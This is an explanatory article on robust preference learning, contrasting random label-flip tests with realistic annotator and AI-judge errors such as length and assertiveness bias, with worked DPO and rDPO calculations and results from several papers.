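# Random Label Flips and Real Annotation Errors in Tests of Robust Preference Learning

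## Preference labels and the random-flip test

Preference learning trains a language model on comparisons. A person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and labels one as better, and training then makes the language model more likely to write responses like the preferred ones. Developers usually apply it after a first round of training on example answers, to make a chatbot more helpful or less willing to assist with harm. Some of the labels are wrong, because annotators tire, misread and disagree, and AI judges have biases of their own. Researchers have therefore proposed robust methods, which are designed to lose little performance when some labels are wrong. They mostly test these methods by flipping a chosen share of the labels in an existing dataset at random and comparing how well each method's results hold up. Researchers disagree about how much this test reveals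 about the mistakes that people and AI judges actually make.

### How a model learns from a preference pair

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as better. Suppose the prompt is "In what year did the Berlin Wall fall?" Response A is a single line giving 1989. Response B is three confident paragraphs on the Cold War that give the year as 1991. A correct label marks A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one.

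To learn from such labels, a method needs an assumption about how quality turns into choices. Nearly all the methods discussed here use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, called its reward, and sets the probability that a judge picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

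where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two responses and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. A gap of 0 makes the choice a coin toss, a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

The older way of using the formula is to train a reward model, a network that scores responses. Its loss on each pair is $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $\phi$ is the network's weights, $y_w$ is the response labelled better and $y_l$ is the other. The loss is small when the network scores $y_w$ well above $y_l$. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model toward high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

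Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. They began from a known result: the best solution to that reinforcement-learning problem is the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescaled. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the new and the old probability, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Since Bradley–Terry uses only differences between two responses to the same prompt, the extra term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

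$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big(g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives response $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how closely training keeps the model to that copy. So $g(y)$ measures how far training has raised the probability of $y$, and the margin $m$ is positive when $g$ is larger for the labelled winner than for the labelled loser.

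Each pair's gradient raises the log-probability of the labelled winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. At the start, $m$ is 0 and every pair has weight 0.5. Suppose other pairs have already moved the model toward short correct answers, so that its margin for A over B is 2. With the correct label, the Berlin pair has weight 0.12, because little is left to learn. With the label swapped, the margin is −2 and the weight is 0.88, so the pair pushes the model about seven times as strongly, in the wrong direction.

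Rafailov and colleagues wanted the weighting because pairs that the model orders wrongly need the most correction, and they found that a version without it could make the model degenerate. However, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ROPO* that the weighting also gives a wrong label the most influence when the model had ordered the pair correctly.

Over a whole dataset, wrong labels partly cancel out correct ones. Liang and colleagues prove that if every label has the same chance $\eta$ of being flipped, with $\eta$ below one half, DPO's ideal solution moves from the true probability $P$ to $P + (1-2P)\eta$. A response with a true preference probability of 90% ends up at 74% when a fifth of the labels are flipped and at 58% when two fifths are, so it stays ahead by a smaller margin. The formula describes the optimum for the whole distribution of pairs and leaves out that a network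 trained on a finite dataset can also memorise particular wrong labels.

### Kinds of wrong label

The reference label is the label taken as correct in a study. It may come from experts, a strong reward model or a known reward function, and it is unrelated to the frozen model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The noise rate is the share of pairs whose label contradicts the reference label, so one dataset can have a different noise rate for each choice of reference.

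Random flips are the simplest synthetic errors. A program swaps the label of every pair, including the Berlin pair, with the same probability (say, 20%), whatever the pair contains.

With margin-dependent flips, a label is more likely to flip when the two responses are closer in quality. The Berlin label would rarely flip, because one answer is right and the other is wrong. If B had also given 1989 and differed from A only in the added history, the label would be much more likely to flip.

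Feature-dependent flips are based on a property of the responses that is unrelated to their true quality, such as length. A program that favours longer responses will often flip the Berlin label, because the worse answer is far longer. It will not flip the label of a pair in which the longer response is also the better one.

In all three cases a researcher writes the rule, sets the rate and knows which labels changed. Natural noise consists of the errors already present in labels from human annotators or AI judges (models that do the labelling). A hurried annotator may mark B because it looks thorough, and an AI judge may do the same because it tends to favour long answers. The researcher doesn't set how often these errors occur and has no record of which labels are wrong.

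Even without random flips, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that judges will sometimes prefer the lower-scoring response, especially when the two scores are close. At a reward gap of 1, this happens 27% of the time. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) defines random flips as swaps, made with a fixed probability below one half, of preferences that already follow the formula. As the reward gap grows, the error rate approaches zero under the formula alone, but with random flips it never falls below the flip rate.

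### The methods under test

Five robust methods, or methods that researchers treat as such, recur in these comparisons.

- cDPO (conservative DPO), from a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, blends the loss for the label as given with a small share $\varepsilon$ of the loss for the opposite label, where $\varepsilon$ is the assumed noise rate.
- rDPO (robust DPO), by Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the opposite-label loss instead, scaled so that random flips at the assumed rate cancel on average.
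- IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, which pulls each margin toward a set target.
- Dr.DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), optimises a more conservative objective over the whole distribution of pairs, to make training less sensitive to pairs with a high loss.
- ROPO, by Liang and colleagues, shrinks the gradient of pairs whose label the model strongly contradicts, and between rounds of training drops the pairs with the largest loss.

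### The test, step by step

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) proposes a method that estimates during training whether each label is right, reversed or close to a tie, and adjusts the loss to match. The paper also clearly specifies a random-flip test, which runs as follows.

1. Take a public dataset and treat its labels as correct. Cho and colleagues use UltraFeedback, about 64,000 pairs whose labels derive from ratings of the responses, and relabel nothing.
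2. Choose the flip rates. Theirs are 0, 5, 10, 20 and 30%; Liang and colleagues go to 40%. At each rate a program selects every training pair independently with that probability and swaps its chosen and rejected responses.
3. Train every method on the same corrupted copy. Cho and colleagues share the random seed across methods, so the same pairs carry wrong labels for all of them, and no method gets an easier set of errors. The starting model, the optimiser and the length of training are also the same.
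4. Score the trained models on data that the flips did not touch. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which an evaluator prefers the trained model's response to a comparison response. In their flip test Cho and colleagues compare with a DPO model trained on the unflipped data, and a reward model does the judging.
5. Compare how far each method's score declines as the flip rate rises.

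The stated noise rate counts only the errors that the researcher added. If 20% of the original labels are already wrong and the program flips 20% at random, it corrects some errors while making others, and 32% of the final labels are wrong. UltraFeedback may have about that many errors in its original labels. On 8,000 held-out pairs, Cho and colleagues found that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels. The reward model makes mistakes too, so that figure is not an exact count of the errors, but the labels in these tests probably contain some errors even when the stated rate is zero.

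The choice of comparison response in the fourth step also affects how to interpret the win rate. If the comparison responses are the same at every flip rate, a falling win rate means that label noise has made the model worse. If they come from a DPO model trained on the same corrupted data, DPO's own win rate is 50% by definition at every flip rate, and another method's win rate can rise with the noise just because DPO is getting worse. Cho and colleagues report both kinds of win rate in different experiments.

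### A worked case

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the random-flip test on safety data in *CompassDPO*. Their method limits the influence of conflicting and high-loss pairs in each training batch. They used PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs and 2,989 test pairs, and labelled the training pairs by which response is safer. They flipped 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the training labels, left the test pairs unchanged, and trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with each method. GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether each model's response was safer than the one the dataset marks as chosen. These are the win rates, in per cent, with the change added.

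| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | Change, 0 to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.23 | 45.07 | 43.16 | 41.82 | −2.41 |
| cDPO | 45.27 | 44.43 | 43.86 | 42.72 | −2.55 |
| IPO | 45.27 | 43.61 | 43.36 | 42.23 | −3.04 |
| rDPO | 46.54 | 46.30 | 44.10 | 42.96 | −3.58 |
| Dr.DPO | 57.41 | 56.57 | 54.81 | 52.93 | −4.48 |
| CompassDPO | 59.92 | 58.18 | 56.51 | 55.14 | −4.78 |

With no flips, the judge preferred the DPO model's response to the dataset's chosen one 44.2% of the time. This win rate rose slightly when a tenth of the labels were reversed, but the sampling error on each figure is about 0.9 points with 2,989 comparisons, so the rise is too small to be meaningful. Even the fall of 2.4 points at 30% is not large relative to that error. Liu and colleagues also measured the share of the model's responses that a safety classifier, MD-Judge, marked as unsafe. For DPO, that share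 changed more, from 57.1% to 69.1%. DPO therefore looks robust to random flips when judged by win rate, but not when judged by unsafe responses.

The last column shows that plain DPO lost the fewest points and CompassDPO the most, although Liu and colleagues write that their method "degrades more gracefully". Their claim is defensible if losses are measured as a share of the gains from preference training. Pythia-2.8B scored 40.2% before any preference training, so DPO had gained only about 4 points and lost about 60% of them at the highest flip rate. CompassDPO had gained almost 20 points and lost about a quarter of them. The share of responses that MD-Judge counted as unsafe rose by 9.0 points for CompassDPO and 11.9 for DPO, but by less than 9.0 for IPO and rDPO.

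The order of the top two methods is also the same at every flip rate, and most of their lead is present with no labels flipped. The flip test cannot show whether that lead comes from tolerance of errors already in the data or from something unrelated to errors, such as a stronger overall push toward refusing.

Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the dataset's chosen ones. As the flip rate rose from 0 to 40%, DPO's win rate fell from 63.0% to 49.6%, and ROPO's from 79.0% to 75.8%. ROPO started ahead and also lost less, in both percentage points and relative terms. On a dialogue dataset, the same change in flip rate lowered DPO's win rate by only 4 points, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

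### Where the test came from, and who still uses it

In learning theory, random classification noise means that each label flips with a fixed probability, regardless of the example's content. Chowdhury and colleagues take their version from 2013 work by Natarajan and others on training classifiers with noisy labels.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons of short video clips. When fitting their reward model, they assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, which amounts to a flip rate of 5% because a random answer is right half the time. They did not corrupt any data to check this assumption. B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, made such errors part of the test. Its simulated teachers compare clips using a known reward function, and the one called "mistake" reverses its answer with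 a fixed probability.

In 2024, Liang and colleagues called random symmetric flips the standard assumption for learning from noisy data. In ordinary classification, errors may run mostly in one direction, as when annotators mistake wolves for dogs more often than dogs for wolves. Liang and colleagues argued that this asymmetry disappears in preference pairs, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary and swapping them changes the label. Their argument covers errors that depend on the class, but not errors that depend on what the responses contain, such as a preference for the longer one.

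The random-flip test remains the usual one in 2026. Cho and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both rely on it for their claims about noisy labels, though Cho and colleagues add a separate trial with tied pairs. Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, use it to check the robustness of a method meant mainly to penalise risky words inside rejected responses. They randomly flipped 20% of the training labels and report that performance on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, dropped by 2.9% for their method and 8.7% for DPO.

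## The case for testing with random flips

Researchers who test with random flips defend the practice because the experimenter has full control over the errors and because there is a clear theory of how such errors affect a model.

### What control over the errors makes possible

When a program flips the labels, the experimenter knows exactly which ones changed. ROPO drops the 20% of training pairs with the largest loss, assuming that wrong labels tend to produce large losses. Liang and colleagues checked this on Reddit summaries by counting flipped labels. Among the 20% of pairs with the largest loss, 60% had flipped labels under ROPO's loss and about 34% under DPO's. With natural noise, someone would have had to relabel the pairs before making this check.

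Random flips also let the experimenter choose the noise rate and test a method at many rates. A released dataset has only one rate, which is usually unknown. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, trained models at eleven rates from 0 to 50% and averaged ten runs at each. Each repeat requires a new training run but no new annotation.

Results from different papers are easier to compare when the papers use the same flip rate. Liang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, and so did Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. DPO's win rate fell by 7.9 points with Mistral-7B and 6.5 with Llama-2-7B in the earlier paper, and by 4.8 with Llama-3.2-3B in the later one. Results for other methods agree less closely. cDPO's win rate fell by 17.4 points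 with Mistral-7B and 5.8 with Llama-3.2-3B, but did not fall with Llama-2-7B. The two papers used different models, judges and comparison responses.

Liang and colleagues add that random flips are a hard case. They report that an earlier method, which used a separate reward model to filter out doubtful pairs, did little against this kind of noise. Random errors also have no pattern, so a method that copes with them cannot be relying on one.

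### Why random flips shrink preferences but do not reverse them

Take a pair for which a judge, before any flipping, would mark $y_1$ as better with probability $P$. After random flips at rate $\eta$, a label in favour of $y_1$ can arise in two ways. Either the judge marks $y_1$ and the program leaves the label alone, or the judge marks $y_2$ and the program swaps it. Adding the two gives the noisy probability, which DPO's ideal solution reproduces:

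$$\tilde P = P(1-\eta) + (1-P)\eta = P + (1-2P)\eta$$

With $P = 0.8$ and $\eta = 0.2$, this is $0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$. Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens in general:

$$\tilde P - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\eta)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Random flips multiply every lead over 50% by the same factor, here 0.6, so a lead of 30 points becomes 18. As long as $\eta$ is below one half, the factor is positive and no preference reverses, even one close to a tie. With enough labels, a learner that only has to identify the better response gets the same answer from the noisy data as from the clean data.

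Random flips preserve the strength of a preference less well. Under Bradley–Terry, flips that lower a probability from 0.8 to 0.68 shrink the reward gap from 1.39 to 0.75. The gap shrinks most for strong preferences. The same flips reduce a gap of 4.6, a 99% preference, to 1.35.

### Correcting the loss when the rate is known

If the flip rate is known, rDPO can use it to undo the shrinkage. The DPO loss of a pair whose unflipped label gives margin $m$ is $\ell(m) = -\log \sigma(m)$, and flipping the label changes it to $\ell(-m)$. rDPO needs a new loss that uses only the observed label and still averages to $\ell(m)$ over the random flips.

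Suppose the new loss is $a$ times the loss for the label as given, minus $b$ times the loss for the opposite label. Its average over flips at rate $\eta$ is

$$\big[(1-\eta)a - \eta b\big]\,\ell(m) + \big[\eta a - (1-\eta) b\big]\,\ell(-m)$$

For this to equal $\ell(m)$, the first bracket must be 1 and the second 0. Solving the two equations gives $a = (1-\eta)/(1-2\eta)$ and $b = \eta/(1-2\eta)$, which is the loss that Chowdhury and colleagues propose:

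$$\hat\ell(m') = \frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(m') - \eta\,\ell(-m')}{1-2\eta}$$

where $m'$ is the margin for the label as given. The average equals the clean loss for any setting of the model's weights, so the two losses have the same minimum. In the example, the noisy labels favour $y_1$ 68% of the time, and the model that minimises the corrected loss arrives at $(0.68 - 0.2)/0.6 = 0.8$.

The Berlin pair shows how the averaging works. At a margin of 2 for the correct answer, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.12 if the label is right and 0.88 if it is swapped. rDPO adds $\eta/(1-2\eta)$ to both weights. At a flip rate of 20%, this adds 0.33, so the weights become 0.45 and 1.21. Averaged over many such pairs, the right labels push the margin up with a force of $0.8 \times 0.45 = 0.36$ and the swapped ones push it down with $0.2 \times 1.21 = 0.24$. The difference is 0.12, which equals the push from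 a clean label under DPO. With flipped labels, the same calculation for plain DPO gives −0.08, so training lowers the margin. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO pushes harder than DPO in the wrong direction on each flipped pair, and the benefit appears only on average.

Correcting the loss for random flips increases its variance. For the DPO loss, flips add a variance of $\eta(1-\eta)m^2/(1-2\eta)^2$ to a pair's corrected loss, which is $0.44m^2$ at a flip rate of 20% and $6m^2$ at 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound under which rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels, or 2.8 times as many at 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. The bound applies to a simplified model whose scores are linear in fixed features, and it assumes that the starting model's responses cover those features well.

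The correction also requires the right flip rate. If the true rate is 20%, a developer who assumes 10% will estimate the 0.8 preference as 0.725, and one who assumes 30% will estimate it as 0.95. Assuming too high a rate can also produce an impossible probability. A true preference of 0.95 becomes 0.77 after flips at 20%, and correcting for 30% turns it into 1.175. The loss then has no minimum, and training can go on widening the margin indefinitely.

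Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on film reviews. They trained GPT-2 large, a small older model, to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone, and used a sentiment classifier as the known reward function. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1 and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, rDPO's average reward was 0.99, the same as that of DPO trained on clean labels. DPO trained on the flipped labels reached 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. rDPO therefore recovered fully at a very high flip rate, but the task is easy, since DPO on clean labels had already reached 0.99 after 200 steps.

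On UltraFeedback, the correction made no visible difference. Nishimori and colleagues gave rDPO the true flip rate, but at 40% flips its win rate was 55.2%, against 55.5% for DPO. This may be because the two methods barely differ early in training. When every margin is 0, DPO gives each pair a weight of 0.5 and rDPO gives each pair $0.5/(1-2\eta)$, so their updates have the same direction and differ only in size. They trained for one pass over the data with a small $\beta$, which probably kept the margins small. Their appendix also gives an rDPO loss that adds the opposite label's loss instead of subtracting it. If their code did the same, their rDPO baseline was a rescaled cDPO.

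### Losses that do not need the rate

Nishimori and colleagues propose a way around the unknown rate. They replace DPO's logistic loss with a symmetric loss, meaning one for which $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ is always the same constant $K$. The sigmoid loss, $\ell(z) = \sigma(-z)$, is an example with $K = 1$. Its average under random flips is

$$(1-\eta)\,\ell(m) + \eta\,\big(K - \ell(m)\big) = (1-2\eta)\,\ell(m) + \eta K$$

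This is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The model with the lowest loss on clean labels therefore also has the lowest loss on flipped ones, and training doesn't require knowing $\eta$. However, the model doesn't learn how strong a preference is. The same sigmoid term makes up the larger part of ROPO's loss, and Liang and colleagues prove that its ideal solution predicts a 100% preference for any response whose true preference is above one half.

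The experiments partly support the theory. Nishimori and colleagues trained a reward model on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit tends to win. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 58.3% for the logistic loss and from 91.2% to 68.8% for the sigmoid loss. The sigmoid loss did better, but its accuracy still fell 22 points in a setting where the theory for unlimited data predicts no drop. On UltraFeedback at the same flip rate, the win rate fell from 63.3% to 60.7% with the sigmoid loss and from 60.3% to 55.5% with DPO.

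### Errors that depend on presentation order

Real judges do not err evenly. An AI judge, for example, may tend to pick whichever response comes first. Nishimori and colleagues proved Liang and colleagues' claim that such unevenness makes no difference in preference data.

Let $\pi$ be the share of pairs in which the first response is better. Let $\varepsilon_p$ be the error rate on those pairs and $\varepsilon_n$ the error rate on the pairs in which the second is better. Assume both error rates are below one half. The proof has three steps.

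1. The model scores a pair by the difference $r(y_1) - r(y_2)$, which changes sign when the responses trade places. The label changes sign too. So "first is better" for $(y_1, y_2)$ and "second is better" for $(y_2, y_1)$ produce the same loss.
2. Toss a coin for each pair, and on heads swap both the order and the label. By step 1 the total loss stays the same, but the better response now comes first half the time.
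3. After the coin tosses, the error rate is $\pi\varepsilon_p + (1-\pi)\varepsilon_n$ whether the better response comes first or second.

Suppose a judge errs on 5% of pairs when the first response is better and on 35% when the second is better, and the better response comes first half the time. In training, its errors are then equivalent to random flips at 20%.

This covers only errors tied to presentation order, and it depends on two conditions that the three steps leave implicit. The better response must be equally likely to come first in every pair, as it is when the order is random, and the judge's bias toward the first response must be equally strong on every pair. Otherwise the average error rate is still correct, but the noise is not uniform, because some kinds of pair have more errors than others.

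The proof does not cover errors tied to content. Nishimori and colleagues motivate their work with an example of such errors, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's. Suppose GPT-4's response is better in 80% of pairs. The annotator then mislabels the other 20%, which are all the pairs where GPT-3.5's response is better. Random flips at a 20% rate would leave four fifths of the labels on those pairs correct. Shuffling the order of the responses does not help, because the errors depend on which model wrote each response. The example also has a 100% error rate on one side, which the proof excludes. In their experiments, Nishimori and colleagues flipped every label with the same probability, so they tested neither errors tied to content nor error rates that differ between the two sides.

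### What well-separated pairs buy

The shrinkage formula assumes unlimited labels. Im and Li study how well a model does after a short training run with plain methods such as DPO and IPO on a finite number of labels. In their setup, each prompt has two possible answers, and the prompts fall into two groups with opposite preferences. They represent each prompt by its embedding, the list of numbers the model's last layer computes for it, and assume that each group's embeddings cluster around an average direction. They describe the data by the angle between the two directions and the concentration $\gamma$, which is larger when the clusters are tighter.

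If the angle is large enough, the share of new examples that the model orders wrongly stays close to zero for any flip rate up to

$$\frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples. With tight clusters and many examples, this limit approaches 50%. Random flips weaken the average signal that separates the groups without turning it around, and when the groups are far apart a slightly misplaced boundary still falls between them. When the clusters are loose or close together, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\eta)^2\big)$, the same dependence on the flip rate as in the bound for rDPO. Im and Li find almost the same result for labels that become less reliable as the two answers get closer in quality.

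Testing the theory on real data required labels that were nearly all correct to begin with. HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human-labelled dialogues from Anthropic, was ruled out because an earlier study had put its noise rate at 25 to 30%. Starting with that many errors would have left out the low noise rates, where the theory predicts almost no damage.

They chose Anthropic's evaluation datasets instead, which use short statements to test whether a model shows a particular behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, the distance between the two groups' average embeddings was 5.1 for the dataset "desire to remove safety precautions" and 18.3 for one on willingness to make acausal trades (bargains between agents that cannot communicate). Accuracy began its roughly linear decline toward 50% at a lower flip rate on the first dataset than on the second. Among the models, the distance was largest in the instruction-tuned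 version of Llama-3.1-8B and smallest in the 3B model, and tolerance of flips followed the same order.

Im and Li suggest measuring this distance before training and choosing a robust method if the distance is small. That seems reasonable, but their cleaner data came with a simpler task. Two long answers to an open question may differ in many small ways, and the experiment does not show how far apart such pairs usually are.

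They remark that the theorem should still apply if each example has its own error rate, with the average replacing $\eta$, because the proof limits only the number of wrong labels. This would make random flips a good stand-in for many other kinds of error. But they expect the risk to rise if someone places the wrong labels in the worst possible way. So the average is probably enough when errors are spread evenly over the data, but may not be when they gather in one region, such as pairs with one very long response.

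### Limits that the defenders concede

Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the flip rate is known, but in practice they tune it. On the Anthropic dialogues they tried rates from 10 to 40%, and 10% gave the best agreement with held-out labels. Those labels come from the same dataset and contain the same kinds of error, so the best-performing rate is not an estimate of the noise rate. It is also far below the 25 to 30% that Im and Li cite for the same data.

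Liang and colleagues say rDPO tolerates noise only if the assumed noise rate is exactly right. Their method, ROPO, has a milder version of this problem. It drops a share of pairs set in advance, and they concede that it may remove good pairs or leave bad ones in when the noise rate is unknown. They recommend dropping 20%, based on published estimates that 20 to 30% of preference labels are wrong.

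Im and Li analysed only the standard losses, so they leave open whether their results hold for the robust methods. They also leave open whether the results hold when new feedback arrives during training.

Nishimori and colleagues concede the most. Their guarantee holds in the limit of unlimited data and, like the rDPO correction, assumes that every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled. They write that real preference data often break this assumption, because annotators are more likely to mislabel two similar responses than two very different ones, and they leave extending the guarantee to such errors for future work.

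## The case for testing with errors like those of annotators and AI judges

Critics of the random-flip test reject the assumption that every pair is equally likely to be mislabelled. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, call it "ungrounded" to treat the chance of an annotation error as independent of the content. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, make the same objection to methods that assume uniform noise. They expect more errors on complex or ambiguous prompts, and they expect AI judges to favour long answers even when these contain false statements.

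On this view, real errors are much more common on some kinds of pair than on others, and most errors on a given kind favour the same sort of response. Random flips have neither property. A method can therefore do well on the flip test by relying on a pattern that does not hold with real errors, such as most labels being correct on every kind of pair.

### A length bias, worked through

Suppose that annotators like long answers and, for simplicity, that a perfect judge would always pick the better response. In a hypothetical dataset, the better response is longer in 80% of pairs, and annotators mislabel 5% of these. In the other 20%, the better response is shorter, as in the Berlin pair, and they mislabel 70% of these. The noise rate is $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 0.18$.

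The table compares these labels with labels made by flipping 18% of the correct ones at random. All figures are percentages.

| | Length-biased errors | Random flips |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are correct, all pairs | 82 | 82 |
| Labels that favour the longer response | 90 | 69 |
| Correct labels where the longer response is better | 95 | 82 |
| Correct labels where the shorter response is better | 30 | 82 |
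| Corrected estimate where the longer response is better | 120 | 100 |
| Corrected estimate where the shorter response is better | 19 | 100 |

The noise rate is the same in both columns. With random flips, the better response gets 82% of the labels on both kinds of pair, so the flips reverse no preference. With length-biased errors, it gets 30% on pairs where it is shorter. DPO's ideal solution reproduces the label frequencies, so it would prefer the worse response on those pairs. Pan and colleagues make the same point more generally. An example's expected loss is a mixture of the losses for the right and wrong labels, weighted by that example's error probability. Where this probability is high, the wrong labels dominate the gradient.

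Length also predicts the biased labels better than quality does. The longer response is preferred in 90% of the biased labels and the better response in 82%. After random flips, the longer response is preferred in only 69% and the better response again in 82%. A model that can learn only one simple rule would therefore fit the biased labels best by preferring long answers.

The last two rows apply the rDPO correction with the true average rate of 18%, which turns an observed share $\tilde P$ into $(\tilde P - 0.18)/0.64$. With length-biased errors, it changes the 30% to $0.12/0.64$, or about 19%, which is further from the true value of 100%. The correction moves every share away from one half, so it enlarges a wrong majority. On the other pairs, 18% is too high a rate, and the correction gives an impossible estimate of 120%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, presents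 this single-rate correction as the remedy for annotators' mistakes and says that rates from 5 to 20%, a range that includes the example's 18%, cover most real noise.

Other robust methods fail here for different reasons. With a symmetric loss, label noise multiplies the clean loss by $1-2\eta$, which is 0.9 where the longer response is better and −0.4 where the shorter one is. Where the factor is negative, minimising the noisy loss maximises the clean one. Filters that drop high-loss pairs, as ROPO does, depend on the model's predictions contradicting wrong labels. If the model has already learned to prefer long answers, its predictions contradict the 10% of labels that favour the shorter response, and six in ten of those labels are correct. Dropping them all lowers the noise rate from 18% to about 16%, but every remaining label then favours the longer response, including on pairs where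 the shorter one is better.

All of this depends on annotators mislabelling more than half of one kind of pair. If they mislabelled 40% of the pairs with a better short answer, the average error rate would be 12%, and the correction would raise the share of labels favouring the short answer on those pairs from 60% to 63%. It would do no harm there but would leave most of the error in place.

Xu and colleagues propose FA-DPO, which corrects each pair with its own flip rate $\varepsilon$. With the right rate of 0.70, the 30% becomes $(0.30-0.70)/(1-1.40) = 1$, the true value. FA-DPO reverses a pair's gradient when $\varepsilon$ exceeds one half, which a uniform correction cannot do. It estimates $\varepsilon$ during training from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable they are to the model, and the gap between their implied rewards.

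These inputs can represent clustering, but not which way the errors lean. For length, FA-DPO uses the average of the two lengths and the size of the difference, and both stay the same whichever response the label favours. It can therefore learn that errors are common when lengths differ a lot, but not that they favour the longer response. If the other inputs did not separate the two kinds of pair in the example, FA-DPO would estimate an error rate of 18% for both and do no better than the uniform correction.

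Method rankings from tests with random label flips may not hold under real annotation errors. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports one case where Dr.DPO performed worse than plain DPO once length-dependent flips reached 20%. How much this matters depends on how strongly errors in real labels concentrate in certain kinds of pairs and favor certain kinds of responses.

### Biases measured in human annotators

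*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) compared the lengths of chosen and rejected responses in human preference data and found a consistent but modest length bias. Length alone could not distinguish chosen from rejected responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found a larger role for length. It compared what people said they valued in AI responses with what they rewarded when rating them. Length carried more weight in the ratings than any other feature, although it did not appear in the survey of stated values.

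Some of the weight people give to length may be a matter of taste. Participants who more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations rewarded length less. Someone who wants a fuller answer makes no error by choosing one, so a preference for length counts as noise only when compared with a reference label that ignores individual taste.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They instructed language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively and hid these instructions from annotators. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, a second marked specific errors and a third rated how assertive and complex each text was. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers also annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

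Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, more of them in assertive responses and fewer in cautious ones. With the cautious instruction, their estimate of the factual error rate rose above the baseline, while the researchers' estimate fell below it. In the Berlin pair, this bias would favour response B, which is confident and wrong.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the result. In a companion experiment with similar annotators, Hosking and colleagues included responses written for a different prompt as an attention check, and annotators rated these below the other response over 97% of the time. Chance-adjusted agreement between annotators was 0.94 for spotting refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, which take more effort to check.

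Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, though this may be partly because better answers sound more confident. The study is limited as evidence here because it collected ratings of single responses rather than preference labels, and its expert labels came from the researchers, who knew the hypothesis.

*Agreement with the user.* *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three human datasets: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers; and Community Alignment, with annotators in five countries. A language model placed each response on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. It matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test responses. The table gives, in percentage points, the share of comparisons in which people preferred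 the more agreeable response minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall lean toward agreement is small, and ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. The middle column is weak evidence of error because agreeing with a valid claim is usually right. The last column comes closer to measuring mistakes, and only Chatbot Arena shows a large lean there. This supports the critics' view that errors are concentrated in particular kinds of pair. It also means that a synthetic agreement bias taken from one dataset would be unrealistic for another.

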